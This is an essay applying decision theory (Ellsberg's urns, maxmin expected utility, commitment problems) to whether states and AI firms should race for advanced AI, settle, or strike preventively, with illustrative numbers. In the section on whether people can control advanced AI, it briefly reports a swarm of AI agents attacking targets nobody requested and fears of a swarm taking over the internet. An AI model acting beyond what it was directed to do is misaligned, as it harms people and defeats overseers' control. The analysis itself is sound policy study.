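# Ambiguity aversion and maxmin reasoning in the choice between racing for advanced AI and settling

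## The choice between racing and settling, and what makes it uncertain

In decision theory, ambiguity is uncertainty in which the probabilities are unknown or only roughly known. Many people prefer a bet at known odds to a comparable bet at unknown odds, a preference that economists call ambiguity aversion. Since the middle of the twentieth century, economists and philosophers have developed several rules for choosing under ambiguity, some of them very cautious. The competition to build advanced artificial intelligence is an obvious candidate for these rules because the stakes are high and nobody has trustworthy odds.

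The competitors are states, above all the United States and China, and the companies that build the most capable systems. A competitor can race, which means developing AI as fast as possible to gain dominance over its rivals. It can settle, which means that the parties agree to limit their race efforts and each receives a share of the benefits of AI. The share a party receives if everyone keeps the agreement is called the guaranteed share. A competitor can also take preventive action, which means using sabotage, attack or coercion to try to stop a rival before it gains a decisive lead.

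### The position in late 2026

In the autumn of 2026, the American and Chinese governments were racing for advanced AI while holding talks about it. After a three-day summit in Washington in September, they announced a channel for handling AI incidents and a dialogue on AI for November, but *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reported no major breakthroughs. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global rules for AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on keeping it under human control. The Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting described no specific safety mechanism, according to *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026).

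The next day the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that the two sides agreed on one point, that neither should launch a major military operation without human involvement. Bessent saw no tension between this agreement and the competition with China. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he also insisted that American laboratories keep their technological lead and defended restrictions on the chips that China can buy. The Commerce Department had tightened those restrictions four days earlier.

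The companies were in a similar position. At the end of September, six AI firms signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms bluntly: "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that pausing AI is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build it first. Yet he says in the same essay that he wants the industry to slow down, and wants Washington to coordinate with Beijing on safety while keeping its export controls.

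None of this amounts to a settlement. An incident channel does not limit how fast anyone develops AI, and neither government has offered the other a share of anything. Export controls hamper a rival but fall well short of sabotage or attack, so it seems best to count them as part of racing.

Strategists disagree about preventive action. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that states could deter one another from racing to build superintelligence by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites them alongside critics including Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who replied that mutual sabotage probably would not work. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses the danger that a state will start a preventive war because it fears AI will give a rival a decisive advantage. The paper notes that writers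 on the subject differ dramatically over how likely such a war is, and their disagreement is a small example of ambiguity.

### Four unknowns

A government or company choosing between racing and settling would want to know who would win a race, what the winner would gain, whether the AI would stay under control, and whether the parties to an agreement would keep their promises.

Eric Drexler's *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* gives the fullest list of doubts about who would win, with ten short-term strategic uncertainties. Some concern the technology: what the next generation of AI will make possible, when and in what order; what weapons and countermeasures it will bring; and whether computing power will be a strong bottleneck. Others concern intelligence about rivals: what a rival has developed itself, what it has stolen, what it knows about one's own systems, and whether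 to believe what one's own agencies claim to know. The rest are whether AI will expose things that states had expected to keep hidden, whether a cyberattack could cripple the AI infrastructure, and whether one side could take a decisive lead and, if so, how likely a pre-emptive response would be.

Drexler writes of the technical doubts that "No degree of intelligence or investment can eliminate these uncertainties." He points out that new algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a given result, so counting a rival's chips is a poor guide to its abilities. AI increasingly automates its own development, which makes sudden leaps more likely. Chinese hackers had access to critical American infrastructure for years before anyone discovered the operation, known as Volt Typhoon, in 2023. It is also uncertain how these doubts will change, since a breakthrough in surveillance might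 remove some of them next year.

Drexler concludes that no actor can have high, justifiable confidence of winning. This is persuasive as far as it goes, but a gambler with a seventy per cent chance of winning also lacks high confidence and may still be right to play. Uncertainty can also make cooperation harder, because a state that cannot see what its rival has built cannot easily tell whether its rival is cheating on an agreement. The essay mostly treats uncertainty as a reason to cooperate, though Drexler does recognise that knowledge could make things worse if a side that came to believe it was losing turned to extreme measures. One such measure, described in a footnote, is a high-altitude nuclear burst that would destroy data centres across hundreds of kilometres without directly harming people.

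The benefit of winning is just as unclear. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes that the first party to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that matches people across most intellectual work) and keep it loyal would dominate the runner-up in every domain and leave it with almost nothing. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), from Perry World House and RAND, treats this as an open question: AGI might fundamentally alter the nuclear balance, or it might mainly give more actors destructive power. In the latter case, winning would be worth much less than the racers suppose. Drexler also leans towards caution, arguing that systems that excel in controlled settings often fail against an opponent who adapts.

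Another uncertainty is whether people can control advanced AI. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated a more than ten per cent chance that AI will cause human extinction within the next decade. Franzen (2026), the journalist who reports this estimate in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, is more afraid of people using AI to oppress and kill other people. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, cites an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, and fears that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

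Amodei also rejects comparing AI development to a throw of dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how people build the technology. In the simplest decision problems, the choice does not affect the odds, just as taking an umbrella does not affect the chance of rain. But a hurried race may well raise the chance of losing control, so racing and settling each need their own odds of catastrophe.

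One might expect a shared danger of this kind to hold everybody back, as the fear of nuclear war did. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* offers a reason to doubt it. In a nuclear standoff, the prize at which striking first becomes as good as waiting is

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

where π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D is the destruction that follows if it does not, and I is a cost the attacker pays either way. Suppose I is 10 and D is 100. At π = 0.5 the prize must reach 120 before a strike is worthwhile. At π = 0.1, with the enemy's retaliation nearly assured, it must reach 1,000. Deterrence works because waiting is safe and striking is not. In a race for AGI, by contrast, the party that waits falls under the leader's domination if the leader succeeds, and shares in the ruin if the leader loses control. Waiting protects it from neither. The contrast depends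 heavily on the assumption that the runner-up ends with almost nothing, which is exactly what the Perry World House and RAND contributors leave open.

Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that mistrust and accusations of AI theft dogged even the modest plan for an alert system. Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies to verify the companies' promises, but he grants that verification between governments is harder. Critics of a moratorium on superintelligence add that each state has an incentive to defect even if all would be better off keeping it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reports this argument and answers it with a game-theoretic model in which, under certain conditions, a moratorium serves each state's own interest. This becomes more likely as states come to expect more harm from losing control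 of AI. If that is right, the unknowns are linked, because a government that fears its own AI has more reason to keep its word.

### Known odds and unknown odds

Ambiguity means that the probabilities are unknown, so an outcome can be impossible to predict without being ambiguous. No amount of study will reveal where a roulette ball will land, but the odds are known. The economist John Maynard Keynes drew this contrast in 1937, in a passage that *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm* (Gilboa and Marinacci, 2011) quotes. He wrote that roulette was not uncertain in his sense, whereas the prospect of a European war was. In current terms, roulette involves risk and the prospect of war involved ambiguity.

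In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg published the standard demonstration that people treat known and unknown probabilities differently. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013) describe it in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*. A known urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. An unknown urn holds 100 balls, each red or black, in an undisclosed proportion. A bet pays $100 if a ball drawn from a chosen urn has a chosen colour, and nothing otherwise. People typically do not care which colour they bet on within an urn, but for either colour they would rather bet on the known urn. Experimenters have since confirmed that such preferences are common.

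No single probability fits these answers. Let q be the chance that someone assigns to drawing red from the unknown urn. If they prefer the known urn when betting on red, q must be below one half. If they also prefer it when betting on black, the chance of black, 1 − q, must be below one half, so q would have to be above one half as well, which is impossible. Risk aversion does not explain these answers either. Every bet pays either $100 or nothing, so the better bet is the one with the higher chance of paying, however much a person dislikes risk.

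One response is that people who answer this way are mistaken. On the Bayesian view, which has dominated economics since the mid-twentieth century, a rational person gives every uncertain event a single probability, even if it has to be subjective. The statistician Leonard Savage showed in 1954 that people whose choices obey certain plausible axioms behave as if they had such probabilities. Gilboa and Marinacci reply that the axioms may give people a reason to adopt a probability but not a way to choose which one, and that it is odd to call an important decision rational when it rests on an arbitrary number.

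Their example is a 70-year-old smoker named John who wants to know his chance of heart disease over the next ten years. Five online calculators, all from reputable medical bodies, gave answers between 25 and 53 per cent. John might reasonably say that he does not know where in that range his risk falls. Heart disease is an easy case, because there is data on a great many patients. Wars, they point out, never repeat in the same or even a similar way, and a race for superintelligence has never happened before.

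The urn may understate the uncertainty of the race. A person drawing from the urn knows that the ball will be red or black. The economist George Shackle, whose work Machina and Siniscalchi survey, was concerned with situations in which people do not know everything that might happen. Drexler's catalogue describes such a situation, and a rule that takes the list of outcomes as given will only partly handle it.

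### Rules for choosing

A prior is a probability distribution that someone holds before seeing further evidence. A set of priors contains all the distributions that a decision maker regards as possible. For the unknown urn, the set might contain every distribution that gives red a chance between 0.4 and 0.6.

Under expected utility, the standard rule, a decision maker multiplies the utility of each outcome (a number for how good it is) by a single probability, adds up the results for each option, and picks the option with the highest total. Under maxmin expected utility, the decision maker calculates each option's expected utility for every prior in the set and picks the option whose lowest expected utility is highest. Under outcome maximin, an older and cruder rule, the decision maker ignores probabilities and picks the option whose worst possible outcome is best. Under minimax regret, the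 decision maker works out how far each option falls short of the best option in each state, and picks the one whose largest shortfall is smallest.

These rules rank the bets on Ellsberg's urns differently. Suppose winning $100 has a utility of 1 and winning nothing has a utility of 0. With the set of priors just mentioned, a bet on red from the unknown urn has a maxmin score of 0.4, because the least favourable prior puts the chance of red at 0.4. A bet on black also scores 0.4, because its least favourable prior puts the chance of red at 0.6. Either bet on the known urn scores 0.5, so the maxmin chooser prefers the known urn for both colours, as most people do. Expected utility with a single estimate of one half ranks all the bets equally. So does outcome maximin, because every bet can pay nothing, and so does minimax regret, because every bet can lose on a draw where its alternative would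 have won.

Ordinary pessimism, in the sense of a single gloomy belief about the urn, can't produce this pattern, because the maxmin chooser evaluates each bet using the prior that is worst for that bet. Likewise, the odds that make racing look worst need not be the odds that make settling look worst. The evaluation also depends heavily on how wide the set of priors is. If the set contains every possible distribution, an option's lowest expected utility is the utility of its worst outcome, and maxmin expected utility becomes outcome maximin.

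### A running example

The following numbers are illustrative. They are not estimates of anything, and their use is to let the rules work on a common case.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Utility of dominance | 100 |
| Utility of a secure half share | 70 |
| Utility of subordination to a rival | 20 |
| Utility of catastrophe | 0 |
| Chance p of winning a race | between 0.5 and 0.9, with 0.7 as the single estimate |
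| Chance k that the parties keep a settlement | varies with the case |

These numbers rest on several assumptions. Half the benefits are valued at well over half of 100, on the argument that advanced AI would create such abundance that a half share would provide most of what anyone could want. The range for p assumes a party at least as likely to win as its rival; if exactly one of the two wins, the rival's chance is between 0.1 and 0.5. Because p covers only winning and losing, catastrophe needs its own probability wherever it is included. The 20-point gap between subordination and extinction is too small for anyone who thinks extinction is far worse. Preventive action has no row in the table because it is another gamble over the same outcomes.

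Ambiguity aversion should make a party settle when k is close to 1 and everybody knows it, because the guaranteed share then resembles an urn with known odds and the race one with unknown odds. But if a rival may be secretly breaking the agreement, the odds of receiving the share are unknown too. A party that judges every option by its least favourable odds could then trust neither the race nor the treaty, and conclude that it had better stop the rival now. *Demonstrating Restraint* suggests that making adversaries more confident that nobody will trample them might be enough to keep them from preventive war, which implies that the same caution could lead them to settle or to strike, depending on what they think possible.

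## Comparing a guaranteed share with a race

We assume for now that everybody is certain to keep a settlement, so the guaranteed share is a sure thing and racing is the only gamble. A party might prefer the share because the rest of the prize would add little to it, or because nobody knows the odds of winning the rest. Drexler relies on both reasons and tends not to distinguish them. In *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, he writes that shared gains grow under uncertainty, as rivals come to see how exposed they all are. The two reasons are worth separating because either can hold without the other.

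### What a larger share would add

Drexler made the argument from abundance in a 2018 talk in London and again in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2024). When resources are fixed, one party's gain is another's loss, and ordinary growth of a few per cent a year changes this only slightly. Advanced AI might expand productive capacity a thousandfold within decision makers' planning horizon. Drexler argues that the difference between taking 50 per cent and taking 90 per cent would then be small compared with the gain available to both parties. He calls such futures Paretotopian, after the Pareto improvement, economists' term for a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off.

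For illustration, Drexler supposes that utility rises with the logarithm of resources, so that every doubling is worth the same. Suppose two parties hold half a unit each today. If the total grows by 50 per cent and they split it equally, each gains ln(0.75/0.5), or 0.41. A party that takes 90 per cent gains 0.99, more than twice as much, and leaves its rival poorer. If the total grows a thousandfold, each party gains 6.91 from an equal split, while a party that takes 90 per cent gains 7.50. Taking the larger share now increases the gain by less than a tenth, and even the rival ends up with 200 times its original resources. In the talk, Drexler describes a future in which billionaires build starships while the global poor have only orbital spacecraft, and says he is serious.

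Under logarithmic utility, the gap in value between a 50 per cent share and a 90 per cent share is ln(1.8), or 0.59, however large the total. Drexler concedes the point in a footnote. A logarithmic function gives the same value to a rise from $100,000 to $200,000 a year as to a rise from $100 million to $200 million, although most people would care far more about the first. He concludes that the value of a difference depends on the position from which one judges it, and that his argument needs a single large step judged from today's position. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a later restatement, repeats these conditions.

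Suppose the winner of a race takes 90 per cent of the resources and the loser takes 10 per cent. With logarithmic utility, racing beats an equal split only if the chance of winning exceeds ln(5)/ln(9), or about 0.73. That threshold is the same whether resources grow by half or a thousandfold, so abundance doesn't affect the choice between a guaranteed half and a gamble on a larger or smaller share.

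Abundance does matter if the race could destroy the growth. Suppose a party that races is sure to get 90 per cent unless a conflict breaks out, in which case it is left with what it has today. If resources will grow by half, it should race only if the chance of conflict is below 59 per cent. If they will grow a thousandfold, the chance must be below 8 per cent. This seems to be the sound part of the argument, and it fits Drexler's remark in the talk that grabbing everything has negative value once the risk is counted.

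The argument is also about resources, and a party that loses a race may lose much more than that. Drexler concedes that the value people place on power over others "remains problematic". He maintains that one party's wealth need not threaten another's security if defences are strong enough, but he leaves most of the case for this to other essays. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* lists economic concentration and the ways such a world might go badly wrong among the topics he says little about. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* shares the premise of abundance, with enough for everyone to live in a way today's billionaires would envy, but it also warns that whichever humans control superintelligence could take over. A subordinate party would be rich only if the winner allowed it. The running example therefore sets the value of subordination at 20, far below what a logarithmic function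 would give to a tenth share of a thousandfold expansion.

### Scoring the race by its lowest expected utility

The other reason for settling is that the odds are unknown. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, gave the maxmin rule an exact form and a set of axioms to support it. The score of an option f is

V(f) = min { E_P[u(f)] : P in C }

where C is the set of priors, u is utility and E_P is the expected value if P is the true distribution. The option with the highest score is chosen by anyone who follows the rule.

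In the running example, a race leads to dominance, worth 100, with probability p, and otherwise to subordination, worth 20. Its expected utility is

100p + 20(1 − p) = 20 + 80p.

With the single estimate of p = 0.7, the race is worth 76 and the share is worth 70, so an expected utility maximiser races. A maxmin chooser considers every p from 0.5 to 0.9 and judges the race by its lowest value, which is 60, at p = 0.5. The share is worth 70 whatever p is, so the maxmin chooser settles.

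The race and the share are equally good at p = 0.625, so the two rules give different answers whenever the single estimate is above 0.625 and the set of priors includes values below 0.625. The weaker side should settle under both rules. Its chance of winning is between 0.1 and 0.5, which makes a race worth between 28 and 60, and settling is better at every estimate in that range. In this example, only the favourite needs ambiguity aversion as a reason to settle.

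The choice between racing and settling depends heavily on how bad it is to lose. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a model in which states regard disempowerment by a rival as no better than nuclear war or disempowerment by misaligned AI. The paper describes this assumption as probably unrealistic, since states would likely rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AIs, and notes that a more realistic value would make racing more tempting in some cases. The running example shows this effect. If subordination were worth 0, like catastrophe, the race would score 70 at the single estimate, and the expected utility maximiser would be indifferent. If it were worth 40, the race would score 70 even at p = 0.5, and the maxmin chooser would be indifferent. The two rules disagree for every value between 0 and 40.

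### Certainty independence and uncertainty aversion

Gilboa and Schmeidler justify going by the lowest figure with a theorem. People whose preferences satisfy certain conditions choose as if they were applying the formula with some set C, and anyone who applies the formula satisfies the conditions. Most of the conditions are standard. For instance, preferences must be complete and transitive, and an option that does at least as well in every state must be at least as good overall. The two distinctive conditions concern mixtures of options, such as letting a fair coin decide which of two bets will pay.

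The standard theory's independence axiom says that someone who prefers f to g must still prefer f when both are mixed in the same proportion with any third option. Certainty independence requires this only when the third option yields the same result in every state. Suppose a government scores the share at 70 and the race at 60, and so prefers the share. Now suppose there is an even chance that some outside event will leave it with an outcome worth 20, whichever it chooses. The scores fall to 45 and 40, and the government still prefers the share. Gilboa and Marinacci compare this kind of mixing to a change in the unit of measurement, which should not reverse anyone's preferences.

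The full axiom is more demanding, and Ellsberg's unknown urn shows what is wrong with it. Suppose someone is indifferent between betting on red and betting on black. Under the axiom, they must remain indifferent when each bet is mixed half and half with the bet on black. Mixing black with black leaves a bet at unknown odds, but tossing a fair coin to choose between red and black gives an even chance of winning, whatever the urn contains. Anyone who prefers known odds will therefore prefer the mixture of red and black, in which the bet on black hedges the bet on red. A sure thing cannot hedge a bet in this way, which is why Gilboa and Schmeidler think the restricted axiom is easier to accept.

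Uncertainty aversion, the positive counterpart, requires that someone who is indifferent between two options find a mixture of them at least as good as either one. Mixing may reduce ambiguity, as the coin does with the urn.

An equal settlement can be seen as the same kind of hedge. A party entitled to half of its own winnings and half of its rival's would receive the same amount whoever won the race.

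The theorem does not show that a government ought to have such preferences or determine which priors belong in the set. Gilboa and Schmeidler suggest two ways to read C. It may represent the beliefs of someone who has too little information to form a single prior, or it may contain the distributions that are possible in a statistical problem. On the second reading, their axioms lead to the criterion that the statistician Abraham Wald proposed in 1950 for experimenters with no known prior. A race for advanced AI fits the first reading better, because nobody has a list of the possible distributions.

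### Settling when every unit counts equally

Diminishing utility already affects the running example, where half the benefits are worth 70 rather than 50. To isolate the effect of ambiguity aversion, suppose utility is linear, so that the thousandth unit is worth as much as the first. A settlement gives each party 500 of the 1,000 units at stake, while a race gives the winner 900 and the loser 100. The chance of winning lies between 0.4 and 0.9.

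The race is now worth 100 + 800p. At the midpoint of the range, p = 0.65, this is 620, so an expected utility maximiser who uses the midpoint chooses to race. At the bottom of the range, p = 0.4, it is 420, so a maxmin chooser takes the guaranteed 500. This result holds even if every unit is worth the same.

Logarithmic utility can be applied to the same shares, measured as gains over today's half unit.

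| Utility | Equal share | Race at p = 0.65 | Race at p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 500 | 620 | 420 |
| Logarithmic | 6.91 | 6.73 | 6.18 |

With logarithmic utility, even the expected utility maximiser settles, and would still settle if 0.65 were a known probability. With linear utility, the maxmin chooser settles only because the odds are unknown. If p were known to be 0.65, the set of priors would contain only that value, and the maxmin chooser would race, as the expected utility maximiser does.

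So the two reasons apply to different kinds of government. One that valued the second half of the world's resources as highly as the first would not be persuaded by Drexler's point about abundance, but might still settle because it was unsure of its odds of winning. One that was sure of its odds might settle anyway because half was nearly enough. Anyone trying to persuade a government to settle would need to know which kind it was.

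### How low the odds must go

The maxmin argument holds only if the share is certain. The share scores 70 because it is worth 70 under every prior. If a rival might break its promise of a share, the promise's value would depend on the prior, and its score would be its lowest value under any of the priors.

It also needs a set of priors that reaches low enough, because ambiguity alone is not sufficient. If p in the running example lay between 0.65 and 0.9, the odds would still be very uncertain, but the race would score at least 72 and the maxmin chooser would race. The top of the range makes no difference. A government that thought its chance might be as high as 0.99 would make the same choice as one that put the upper limit at 0.7, provided both had the same lower limit. Many people will find this excessive, and less extreme rules also give some weight to the better odds.

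In practice, people arguing about whether to race would end up arguing about the lower limit of the range. An intelligence agency that raised it from 0.6 to 0.65 would reverse the recommendation, and would probably know this. Drexler's list of strategic unknowns is a good reason to use a wide range, but it does not determine where the range should end.

Doubts about whether finishing first would bring dominance are better evidence for a low limit. In a post for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz separates the claim that some possible AI could give a state a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an advantage sufficient for complete world domination, from the claim that the United States could build such an AI soon enough to justify the effort. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still failed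 to impose the governments it wanted. The post also mentions the people of North Sentinel Island, who have stone-age technology and have driven off every attempt at contact. That example is weaker, as Mateusz partly concedes, because industrial countries have little to gain there and have never tried very hard.

Finishing first may not bring dominance, and finishing second may not bring subordination, so p can be well below the chance of finishing first. Mateusz expects that a race without a decisive winner could end in something like the Cold War. This third outcome would be dangerous but better than subordination. Suppose such a standoff is worth 50 and follows half of all races, whoever finishes first. A party with a 0.7 chance of finishing first then has a 0.35 chance of dominance, a 0.5 chance of a standoff and a 0.15 chance of subordination. The race is worth 35 + 25 + 3 = 63, so even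 an expected utility maximiser with no doubts about these figures would take the guaranteed share, which is worth 70. Doubt that winning brings a decisive advantage may therefore be a better argument for settling than ambiguity aversion is, at least for people who reject the maxmin rule.

### Averaging over the unknown odds

Many Bayesians reject maxmin reasoning. They think a government that does not know p should weigh each possible value by how likely it is and take the average. If every value from 0.5 to 0.9 seems equally likely, the average is 0.7 and the race is worth 76. Only the average matters because the value of the race, 20 + 80p, is linear in p. On this view, a government that is sure p is 0.7 should make the same choice as one that has no idea where p lies between 0.5 and 0.9. They also object that using only the worst case, 0.5, ignores most of what a government believes.

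The objection is very persuasive for Ellsberg's urn. Nothing suggests that the unknown urn holds more red balls than black, and treating the colours alike gives red a chance of one half, the same as in the known urn. Someone who distrusts this reasoning can toss a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on, and the chance of winning will be one half whatever mix of balls the urn holds.

Gilboa and Marinacci reply that real decisions rarely have this symmetry. Their example is whether the average temperature will rise by at least four degrees in ten years. Having two possible outcomes doesn't justify giving each a probability of one half, since the same reasoning would also give one half to a rise of at least five degrees. People know enough about the climate to reject equal probabilities, but not enough to settle on a single distribution. In the race, equal probabilities would likewise give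 a side a one-half chance of winning if the possible outcomes are "we win" and "they win", but only one third if "nobody wins" is added.

Even when the range of p is agreed, the average chance of winning depends on how belief is spread over that range. Spreading it evenly over p gives 0.70. One could just as well spread it evenly over the odds in favour, which run from 1 to 1 up to 9 to 1 and give an average of about 0.80, or over the odds against, which give about 0.66. The race is then worth 76, 84 and 73 respectively. All three values exceed a share worth 70, so the choice among them does not affect the decision. If the share were worth 75, settling would be better under the third method and racing under the other two, even though the facts about the race were the same.

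In *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?* (2009), Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler raise the same objection to arbitrary priors and think it is more rational to admit ignorance. Gilboa and Marinacci apply this point to national leaders considering military action. In their view, leaders who do not form Bayesian probabilities are not making a mistake.

This is a fair reply to anyone who insists on a single number, but it does not establish the maxmin rule. The limits of the set are open to the same complaint. Nobody has shown that p could be 0.5 but not 0.45, and a maxmin chooser relies on the lower limit as heavily as a Bayesian relies on the average. Either can check how far their number would have to move to change their choice. In the running example, the maxmin chooser settles if the lower limit is anywhere below 0.625, and the Bayesian races if the average is anywhere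 above it. Neither needs a very precise number, so showing that the inputs are arbitrary does not resolve their disagreement.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The ambiguity aversion literature*, argue more broadly that economists who accept Ellsberg's choices as rational must also accept behaviour that most of them would call absurd, such as avoiding information or letting irrelevant sunk costs affect a decision. They suggest instead that people have learned to distrust unknown odds because in ordinary life somebody may be manipulating them, and that people then misapply this sensible habit to an experimenter's urn. This is a plausible explanation of the urn choices, but it is a weaker objection to caution in a race for AI, where a rival really is trying to change the odds and has good reason to hide how far it has succeeded.

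## When the guarantee itself is in doubt: racing and preventive action

A rival that can hide its progress can also cheat on an agreement, so in practice the promised share is a gamble too. Suppose the parties keep a settlement with chance k, and a party whose rival breaks it ends up subordinate. The settlement is then worth

70k + 20(1 − k) = 20 + 50k

while a race is still worth 20 + 80p. A maxmin chooser scores the settlement at the lowest k and the race at the lowest p, and therefore settles only if 50 times the lowest k exceeds 80 times the lowest p.

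For the favourite in the running example, p is at least 0.5, so the lowest k must exceed 0.8 for it to settle. A cautious government that took the share when the share was certain would race if it thought the treaty might have only a three-in-four chance of surviving, because it would score the treaty at 57.5 and the race at 60. An expected utility maximiser with p = 0.7 races whatever k is, because even a certain share is worth less than 76.

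A rival might try to make up for the doubt by offering a larger share, but this works poorly when trust is low. If the lowest k is 0.6, the share would have to be worth almost 87 for settling to beat racing. If the lowest k is 0.5, it would have to be worth more than 100, the value of dominance itself, so no offer could be enough. A larger share for one side also leaves less for the other, which then has more reason to cheat. Another possibility is to make betrayal less damaging. With the lowest k at 0.6 and the share at 70, the favourite would settle if betrayal left it with anything better than 45, perhaps because the treaty let each side keep enough computing power to catch up.

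### A laggard with the option of striking

Suppose a party that is behind has a chance of winning a race between 0.1 and 0.5, and thinks the chance that its rival will keep a settlement is between 0.4 and 0.9. It can also strike the rival's AI programme. A successful strike is worth 55, since it removes the immediate danger but leaves both sides poorer and hostile. A failed strike is worth 10, which is worse than subordination, because the rival retaliates. The trailing party's military estimates that the chance of success, q, is between 0.7 and 0.9, so the strike is worth 10 + 45q.

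| Option | Score at the lowest chance | Score at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 28 | 44 |
| Settle | 40 | 52.5 |
| Strike | 41.5 | 46 |

The maxmin chooser attacks, even though an expected utility maximiser who uses the midpoints would clearly prefer to settle. Maxmin selects the option with the best worst case, however violent, and here that is the strike because its odds have the narrowest range.

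The result is fragile. If the strike might have only an even chance of success, its score falls to 32.5 and the maxmin chooser settles. The same happens if the lowest k rises from 0.4 to 0.44, or if subordination is worth 23 instead of 20. The range for the strike is also the least believable of the three, because nobody has ever tried to destroy a superpower's AI programme and the people who estimate the odds may be the ones who would carry out the attack. A government that took ambiguity seriously would have to doubt its own plans for a strike as much as it doubts its rival's promises.

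Here a slightly better offer would also work, since the laggard would settle for a share worth 74. But if the lowest k were 0.25, even a promise of everything would score only 40, still below the strike. If verification through inspections narrows the range for k from 0.4–0.9 to 0.6–0.7, the maxmin score of the settlement rises from 40 to 50, while an expected utility maximiser sees no improvement because the midpoint stays at 0.65. For cautious governments, then, verification and enforcement generally matter more than the size of the promised share.

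They are also hard to provide. In the Perry World House and RAND volume, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control. Nuclear technology has a narrow range of uses and needs facilities that outsiders can observe, whereas military and civilian AI are often the same. Checking limits on AI would mean looking into a state's military and economic secrets. Vaynman and Volpe propose a more modest alternative, a cartel of leading states and companies that enforces visible differences between military and civilian systems, for example through distinct hardware. That might make some promises easier to check, but it would not reveal whether a rival was secretly training a much more capable model.

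### Why a better bargain may not prevent war

Political scientists studied untrustworthy promises long before anyone applied the problem to AI. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, starts from a puzzle. War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so some division of the whole should leave both better off than fighting. Suppose state A would win a war with probability p, and war would destroy a fraction d of the prize. A can expect p(1 − d) from fighting. If B offers that much, A has no reason to fight, and B keeps what the war would have destroyed. When both sides know all this, B prefers making the offer to fighting, however large the offer has to be.

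Even if nobody can divide dominance in AI, the obstacle to a settlement is still commitment. Powell points out that two states could agree to a lottery with the same odds as the war, and both would gain by avoiding the destruction. But the loser could refuse to accept the result. Powell compares this to arbitration, which saves the parties the cost of a lawsuit only if it is binding.

The problem is worst when power is shifting. A rising state can promise to treat its rival well, but once it is stronger it will want better terms. Let its chance of winning a war rise from p to p + Δ. If the declining state waits, it will eventually have to concede (p + Δ)(1 − d), the amount the stronger rival could then get by fighting. If it attacks now, it can expect (1 − p)(1 − d). For a state that cares enough about the future, attacking is better whenever

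Δ(1 − d) > d.

If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, a shift in power of more than 0.25 is enough to cause war, even if neither state is mistaken about anything. Both states would like the rising state to be able to promise restraint, but they know it will have no reason to keep the promise.

The formula also limits how often this can happen. Even if the rising state went from no chance of victory to certain victory, the declining state would attack only if war destroyed less than half of the prize, and a nuclear war would surely destroy more. But the formula assumes that war would be just as destructive after the shift. A state with a decisive advantage in AI might be able to defeat its rival with almost no losses, and could then demand nearly everything. Waiting would leave the declining state with very little, and if it cared enough about the future, it might accept a very destructive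 war to avoid that. The risk of preventive war therefore depends heavily on whether advanced AI could make a nuclear-armed state defenceless.

James Fearon, who developed much of this theory, argues in an essay for Perry World House and RAND that AGI will not make a disarming first strike reliable or provide a perfect defence against nuclear attack. Nobody could test such a strike realistically, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons, disconnect them from networks or find other ways to deliver them. On this view, the loser of an AI race would be poorer and weaker but still safe from invasion. In the laggard's example, that makes subordination less bad, which raises the floor for both racing and settling but not the value of a failed strike. If subordination is worth 40, settling scores 52 and striking still scores 41.5. This seems to be the best argument against preventive action,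 because it holds even if the rival can't be trusted. But leaders have to believe it, and Karl Mueller warns in the same volume that they may attack out of fear of a first strike that is technically a fantasy.

### When uncertainty causes war and when it prevents it

Powell deliberately leaves uncertainty out. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro include it and find that it matters a great deal. Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains that if everyone could see a state's military investments, and those investments took time to pay off, rivals would deter the state from making them. The shift in power would never begin, so there would be nothing to fight over. War therefore requires uncertainty about whether a shift is coming. A state that wants to overturn the balance has a strong incentive to arm secretly, and rivals can't distinguish its denials from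 those of a state that isn't arming. They may therefore attack a state that was never arming.

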